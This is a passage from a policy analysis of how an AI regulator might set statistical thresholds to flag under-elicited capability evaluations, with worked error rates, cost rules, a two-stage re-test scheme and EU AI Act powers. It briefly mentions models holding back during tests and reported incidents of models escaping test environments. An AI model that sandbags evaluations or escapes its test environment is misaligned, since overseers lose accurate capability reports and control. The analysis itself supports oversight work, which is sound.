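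| Base rate | 1-logit shortfall, 5% stated rate | 1-logit shortfall, 1% stated rate | 2-logit shortfall, 5% stated rate | 2-logit shortfall, 1% stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 21% | 25% | 51% |
| 10% | 44% | 59% | 65% | 85% |
| 30% | 76% | 85% | 88% | 96% |

The same flag is therefore probably right on the pessimistic view but not on the optimistic one. If 2% of reports were under-elicited, the regulator would open nearly eight inquiries for each under-elicited report it found.

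Tightening the threshold from a 5% to a 1% stated false-alarm rate removes four-fifths of the false alarms, but detection also falls from 36% to 13%. At a base rate of 10%, the share of correct flags therefore rises only from 44% to 59%. Out of 1,000 reports, the regulator would have 9 false alarms instead of 45, and 87 misses instead of 64. The stricter threshold works better for large shortfalls, which it can still detect.

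The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a report is not under-elicited. If 10% of all reports were under-elicited and the stated false-alarm rate were 5%, 7% of unflagged reports would be under-elicited. If the base rate were 30%, the figure would be 22%.

The share of flags that are right may be lower than the table shows, because the false-alarm rate can be higher than stated. If a developer's models are naturally 0.5 logits below the line in hacking, the regulator falsely flags 16% of its honest reports and catches 61% of its 1-logit shortfalls. At a base rate of 10%, only 30% of the flags on that developer's reports would be right.

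The calculation also assumes that each report has either no gap or a gap of exactly 1 or 2 logits, but real gaps vary. If gaps follow the exponential distribution assumed earlier and the reference scores are accurate, the regulator would flag about 15% of reports at the 5% stated rate.

| Smallest gap that counts | Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 logits | 29% | about 60% |
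| 1 logit | 8% | about 30% |
| 2 logits | 0.7% | about 4% |

The regulator flags the same reports in every row. Depending on the cut-off, it could truthfully tell the public that all its flags were right or that most were wrong, so it has to set the cut-off before it publishes a success rate.

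## What threshold a regulator could defend

A regulator has to decide what it will do about a flagged report before it can choose a threshold. It can act on weaker evidence when it asks for documents than when it imposes a fine, because an unnecessary request takes a developer a few days to answer, while an undeserved fine could cost the developer millions.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a report is under-elicited. C_false is the cost of acting on the report if it is adequate, and C_miss is the loss from not acting if it is under-elicited. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

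p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The costs in the next table are invented.

| Action | C_false | C_miss | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document request | €20,000 | €380,000 | 5% |
| Independent re-test | €200,000 | €800,000 | 20% |
| One-month delay to a release | €6 million | €4 million | 60% |
| Fine | €9.5 million | €0.5 million | 95% |

C_miss differs between the rows because each action prevents a different part of the harm. Documents can show that a developer stopped testing early, but not what the model would have scored with more testing. A delay keeps a model with weak safeguards off the market for a month. A fine comes too late to prevent the harm and mainly deters future cases, so a regulator in doubt loses little by not imposing one.

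The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and people who disagree about the dangers of AI will disagree about that ratio. Someone who puts C_miss for a delay at €54 million instead of €4 million would delay a release at a probability of 10% instead of 60%. C_miss also depends on the model. If even a competent score would be far below the level at which the developer must add safeguards, a shortfall does little harm. A regulator could reasonably set a higher probability threshold for such models and a lower one for models close to that level.

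### From costs to a flag line

The share of flags that are right is an average over all flagged reports. A report just below the flag line is less likely to be under-elicited than that average suggests, so the regulator needs the probability for the exact score. If every under-elicited report has a shortfall of 1 logit, a normal approximation for the worked example gives

odds of under-elicitation = b / (1 − b) × exp((d − 0.5) / 0.73²)

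Here, b is the base rate, d is how far the score is below its prediction in logits, and 0.73 is the typical prediction error. The exponential is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often under-elicited and adequate reports produce that score. At d = 0.5, halfway between the scores expected from the two kinds of report, the ratio is 1 and the score is no evidence either way.

For the developer who reported 50%, d is 1.2 and the likelihood ratio is about 3.7. At a base rate of 10%, the probability that the report is under-elicited is 29%. With the invented costs, that probability would justify a re-test but not a delay. The next table gives the scores below which each action would be justified.

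| Action | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document request | 55% | 75% | 86% |
| Independent re-test | 35% | 57% | 73% |
| One-month delay | 17% | 34% | 51% |
| Fine | 5% | 12% | 21% |

If 30% of reports were under-elicited, the regulator would hardly need a flag to justify a document request that takes little work, and should make such requests even about some scores above the predicted 77%.

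The last two rows are much less reliable than the first two because they depend on the tails of the normal distribution. Suppose one honest model in ten is an outlier, as in the earlier example, and the base rate is 10%. The re-test line barely moves, but no score, however low, would raise the probability of a 1-logit shortfall above about 51%, because honest outliers also produce very low scores. For 2-logit shortfalls, the ceiling would be about 82%, which is enough to justify the delay but not the fine.

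The calculation can also start from a threshold and find how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a false alarm, to justify it. The results below are for the usual thresholds and assume a base rate of 10%.

| Stated rate | Flag below | Probability of under-elicitation at the flag line | Implied C_false relative to C_miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 13% | about one-seventh |
| 5% | 47% | 34% | about half |
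| 1% | 31% | 66% | about twice |

A regulator that re-tested only reports flagged at a 1% stated rate would be treating a wasted re-test as about twice as bad as a missed shortfall. That would be hard to defend for a model that could help attack a power grid. The 5% rate is conventional in statistics, but a regulator using it would still have to explain why a wasted re-test is half as bad as a miss.

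### A loose flag followed by a re-test

A regulator can tolerate many false alarms at the first stage if a better test follows. Suppose it flags every score below about 64%, which is a 20% stated rate in the worked example. This catches about 69% of 1-logit shortfalls. An independent team then re-tests each flagged model, with a 5% chance of finding a shortfall where there is none and a 90% chance of finding a real one. If the errors at the two stages are independent,

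false alarms = 20% × 5% = 1%

detection = 69% × 90% = 62%

A single threshold with a 1% stated rate has the same false-alarm rate but catches only 13% of the shortfalls. The next table compares the procedures for 1,000 reports, of which 100 are under-elicited by 1 logit.

| Procedure | Re-tests | Under-elicited reports found | Adequate reports wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% threshold alone | 0 | 13 | 9 |
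| 5% threshold alone | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| 20% threshold, then a re-test | 249 | 62 | 9 |
| Re-test of every report | 1,000 | 90 | 45 |

The two-stage procedure needs about four re-tests for each under-elicited report it finds. It would need about 17 at a base rate of 2% and about two at 30%. A regulator that receives twelve reports a year and re-tests a quarter of them would run three re-tests, which would cost €600,000 at the invented price.

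Two stages also protect honest developers whose models are weak at hacking. If such a developer's scores are normally 0.5 logits below the line, the loose threshold flags 43% of its reports, but only about 2% would end in a wrong accusation. With the 1% threshold alone, 4% would. One good re-test would give the regulator the independent evidence it needs to lower its prediction for that developer's later models.

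The 20% false-alarm rate is easier to support with data than the 1% rate. With twelve reference models, ranking the residuals can establish any rate down to 7.7% without assuming a normal distribution. But the 20% has to apply to the whole report, for example through a pooled test. A regulator that applied it separately to 12 independent scores would flag 93% of honest reports.

The re-test can reach the assumed accuracy on a 40-task test if the developer and the outside team each run it three times. It is more doubtful that the re-test's errors are independent of the original flag, because some honest reports are flagged when the model was unlucky, and an unlucky model will tend to do better when tested again. With three runs each, this would raise the re-test's false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%, and the overall false-alarm rate from 1% to about 1.7%. The regulator could avoid most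 of this increase by asking the developer to repeat its own test before comparing its results with the outside team's.

Misses may also be correlated, for example if the model holds back in both tests. If the re-test could not detect one shortfall in five for reasons like this, overall detection would fall from 62% to about 50%.

Requesting documents between the two stages would avoid some of the re-tests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the regulator used the replies to clear 60% of the false alarms but also wrongly cleared 10% of the under-elicited reports. Re-tests per 1,000 reports would fall from 249 to 134, and detection from 62% to 56%. The regulator could usefully ask about the number of attempts, the computing budget, how the developer counted refusals, and whether the score was still rising when testing stopped.

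The regulator should also re-test some unflagged reports at random. In the example, 31 of the 751 unflagged reports are under-elicited. With twelve reports a year, one random re-test would bring the annual total to four, at a cost of €800,000. A developer that kept every score just above the flag line would then have a one-in-nine chance of a re-test on each report, and a 45% chance of at least one over five reports.

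The regulator should not accuse anyone on the basis of a single re-test of a randomly chosen unflagged report. Only about 4% of unflagged reports are under-elicited, so a re-test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce more false findings than true ones. The regulator would need a second re-test to tell them apart.

### What a flag could lawfully trigger

The European Union has the most relevant legal powers as of December 2026. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *Article 90* of the Act covers alerts from a panel of independent scientists, *Article 91* information requests, *Article 92* evaluations, *Article 93* corrective measures and *Article 101* fines. The Commission's procedural regulation from July,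 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adds interim measures.

None of these texts mentions statistical flags or states a probability. The last column of the table is an interpretation that no court has tested.

| Step | Condition in the text | Would a flag be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Panel alert | "Reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level | Probably not alone |
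| Document request | Information is necessary to assess compliance | Probably |
| Re-test | Earlier information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risk | Possibly, most safely after a document request |
| Mitigation measures | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | No |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Necessary and appropriate" | Very unlikely |
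| Interim ban | Urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement | No |
| Fine | Intentional or negligent infringement, after a hearing | No |

The Commission doesn't need to suspect a developer of anything before requesting documents. It has to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information it wants and a deadline, but it could send a request about any covered report, flagged or not. The flag would mainly help it decide which developers to ask first. A developer that gives a misleading answer risks a fine, which makes the answer more informative than the original report.

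The Act gives the AI Office two routes to a re-test. To check compliance, the Office must first find that the information it has gathered is insufficient. To investigate systemic risk, it does not have to request documents first. Under either route, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The mitigation step requires an evaluation, so the law already separates suspicion from confirmation, much as the two-stage procedure does.

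The Commission could ask for the access that a good re-test needs. Under the July regulation, this can include the model's weights and everything the developer's employees can use, and the Commission can specify the speed and capacity it requires. It can also order the developer to switch off logging of its tests. When it appoints outside experts, it must take into account their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but it may make it harder to appoint evaluators who learned their elicitation skills by working with those developers.

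A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose one, the Commission must show intent or negligence, and a residual does not establish either. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. Delaying a release is difficult because developers often publish their safety reports on the day they release the model, so the regulator may have no score to flag until the model is already available.

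The scientific panel could cite a flag, together with other evidence, as a reason for an alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel. The panel can also start an information request if one-third of its members authorise it, and a low score is a more natural reason for a request than for an alert.

The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two groups, one on security, external evaluation and monitoring,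 and the other on copyright and training data.

DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that all the leading companies answered the safety questions. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first step is always to request information, but that investigations are also possible. None of the reported requests concerns an unexpectedly low score.

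The Act's scope is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. That argument arose from the escapes during tests. It might be weaker for a score that a developer publishes to support a release, because the score then concerns a model on the market, but the question is open. The Commission's capacity for re-tests is also incomplete, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building its own secure test environments.

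US state law gives regulators less authority. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect most careless reports. It also does not give the state a general power to re-test models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027.

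Evaluators who work inside a developer could repeat a suspicious test while the model's release can still be delayed. Hungary has proposed involving external evaluators in the laboratories that build advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. If a developer admits them voluntarily, the regulator needs no legal standard of suspicion, but the developer can end the arrangement.

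### How three other regulators chose alarm thresholds

Bank supervisors faced a similar choice in the 1990s. Banks use their own models to estimate how much they could lose in a day, and a bank that understates its risk can hold less capital. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body, set out how to check these models. If a model is accurate, losses should exceed its estimate on 1% of days. Supervisors count how often this happens over 250 trading days and place the bank in a green zone (up to four times), a yellow zone (five to nine) or a red zone (ten or more).

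The Committee published the probabilities of both kinds of error. The table gives the corresponding binomial probabilities, assuming independent days.

| True share of days with an exception | Yellow or red zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 56% | 3% |
| 3% | 87% | 22% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 80% |

The Committee thus accepted that about one accurate model in nine would leave the green zone. It could accept this rate because the consequences increase in steps. In the yellow zone, supervisors normally raise the multiplier that determines the bank's capital from 3 to between 3.4 and 3.85, and the bank can offer explanations. In the red zone, the multiplier rises to 4 and supervisors generally presume that the model is faulty. An AI regulator could copy these steps, but it would have too few results to match the Committee's precision. A bank supplies 250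 results a year, and a developer that published four reports a year would need more than 60 years to supply as many.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, starts from the loss it wants to detect. At plants that process plutonium in bulk, inspectors compare the amount that should be present with the amount measured. The two nearly always differ, because no measurement is exact. The IAEA's standard calculation uses a false-alarm probability of 5% and a detection probability of 95%. Each corresponds to 1.645 standard deviations, so a loss must be 3.29 standard deviations to meet both targets.

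The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity because it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from that amount. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1%, the standard deviation is 80 kg. The smallest loss that an annual balance can detect while meeting both targets is therefore about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities. A lower alarm threshold would cause constant false alarms, so the IAEA also relies on more frequent balances, seals and cameras.

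In the worked example, a shortfall would have to be about 2.6 logits to meet the same two targets, enough to lower a score from 77% to 20%. Like the IAEA, an AI regulator would need other evidence to find smaller shortfalls. The regulator also knows less than the IAEA about its errors. Inspectors can measure a known sample many times to learn how accurate an instrument is, whereas the regulator has only twelve residuals and cannot be sure that any of the reference scores is correct.

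English hospital regulators had to deal with differences between institutions that nobody could fully explain. Spiegelhalter and colleagues described the statistical methods in *Statistical Methods for Healthcare Regulation* (2012). They convert each indicator, such as a death rate, to a standard score and widen the expected range to allow for ordinary differences between hospitals:

standard score = (observed − expected) / √(sampling variance + variance between hospitals)

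Suppose a large hospital's death rate is 6% above expectation, with a sampling error of 2%. Counting only sampling error, its score is 3, which looks alarming. The score falls to about 0.95 if it also accounts for an ordinary 6% variation between hospitals, caused by patients' circumstances that the prediction leaves out. An alert in such a system leads to questions or an inspection, since poor care is only one possible cause of a high death rate.

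Developers also have lasting strengths and weaknesses, so an AI regulator needs the same correction. In England, the variation between institutions can be estimated from well over 100 hospital trusts. If that variation is normally distributed, a 90% interval for its standard deviation would be within about 10% of the estimate with 150 trusts. With four developers, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even before allowing for the noise in each developer's average.

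### The harm from each kind of error

Developers could reasonably object that a flag would damage their reputation before anyone had checked it. According to Mondaq, the Commission did not publicly identify the recipients of its August safety requests. But by November Virkkunen was discussing the follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic with journalists, so a developer cannot count on confidentiality. If publicity raised the cost of an unjustified document request from €20,000 to €1 million, the probability needed to justify a request under the cost rule would rise from 5% to 72%. A regulator that wants to use a loose threshold should therefore keep unconfirmed flags private.

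Public flags could also lead an honest developer with a specialised model to publish fewer scores, or to spend time explaining a harmless weakness in hacking. Fixed rules about which tests developers must report would limit the under-reporting. Developers whose models often score below the threshold would still have to explain themselves, at least until a re-test gave the regulator a better prediction.

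False alarms also take up staff time. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. A team of that size could manage three extra inquiries a year, but dozens would compete with investigations of actual incidents, which are probably a better use of the same people. This workload is a reason to limit the number of tests and to ask for documents before a re-test, but it is a weak argument for a 1% threshold because so few developers publish frontier reports.

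Critics of the current system worry more about misses. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that evaluations should not provide a "false sense of security". An unflagged report could provide one if a developer presented it as approved. In the worked example, with a base rate of 10%, passing the 1% threshold lowers the probability of under-elicitation only to 9%, while passing the 20% threshold lowers it to 4%. Neither figure applies if the reference scores are also too low.

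Barnett and Thiergart would instead place the burden on developers, who would have to list the assumptions behind each evaluation, including adequate elicitation, and justify them to outside experts. If the justification were inadequate, development would have to stop. Under that rule, a normal residual would not excuse a developer from explaining how it tested the model. But a regulator would need a standard for an adequate explanation, and Barnett and Thiergart think one exists only for some risks. For misuse, testers can compare their elicitation with what malicious users could manage. For models that might cause harm autonomously, testers would have to get close to the limit of the model's ability, and it is unclear how anyone could show that they had.

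An open letter to EU leaders calls for something closer to the two-stage procedure. Its signatories include several civil society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they object that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

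More capacity for re-tests would reduce the harm from both false alarms and misses, since a re-test can clear an honest developer or expose a shortfall. Until that capacity exists, the regulator should describe an unflagged report as "not selected for follow-up" and avoid words such as "passed" or "verified".
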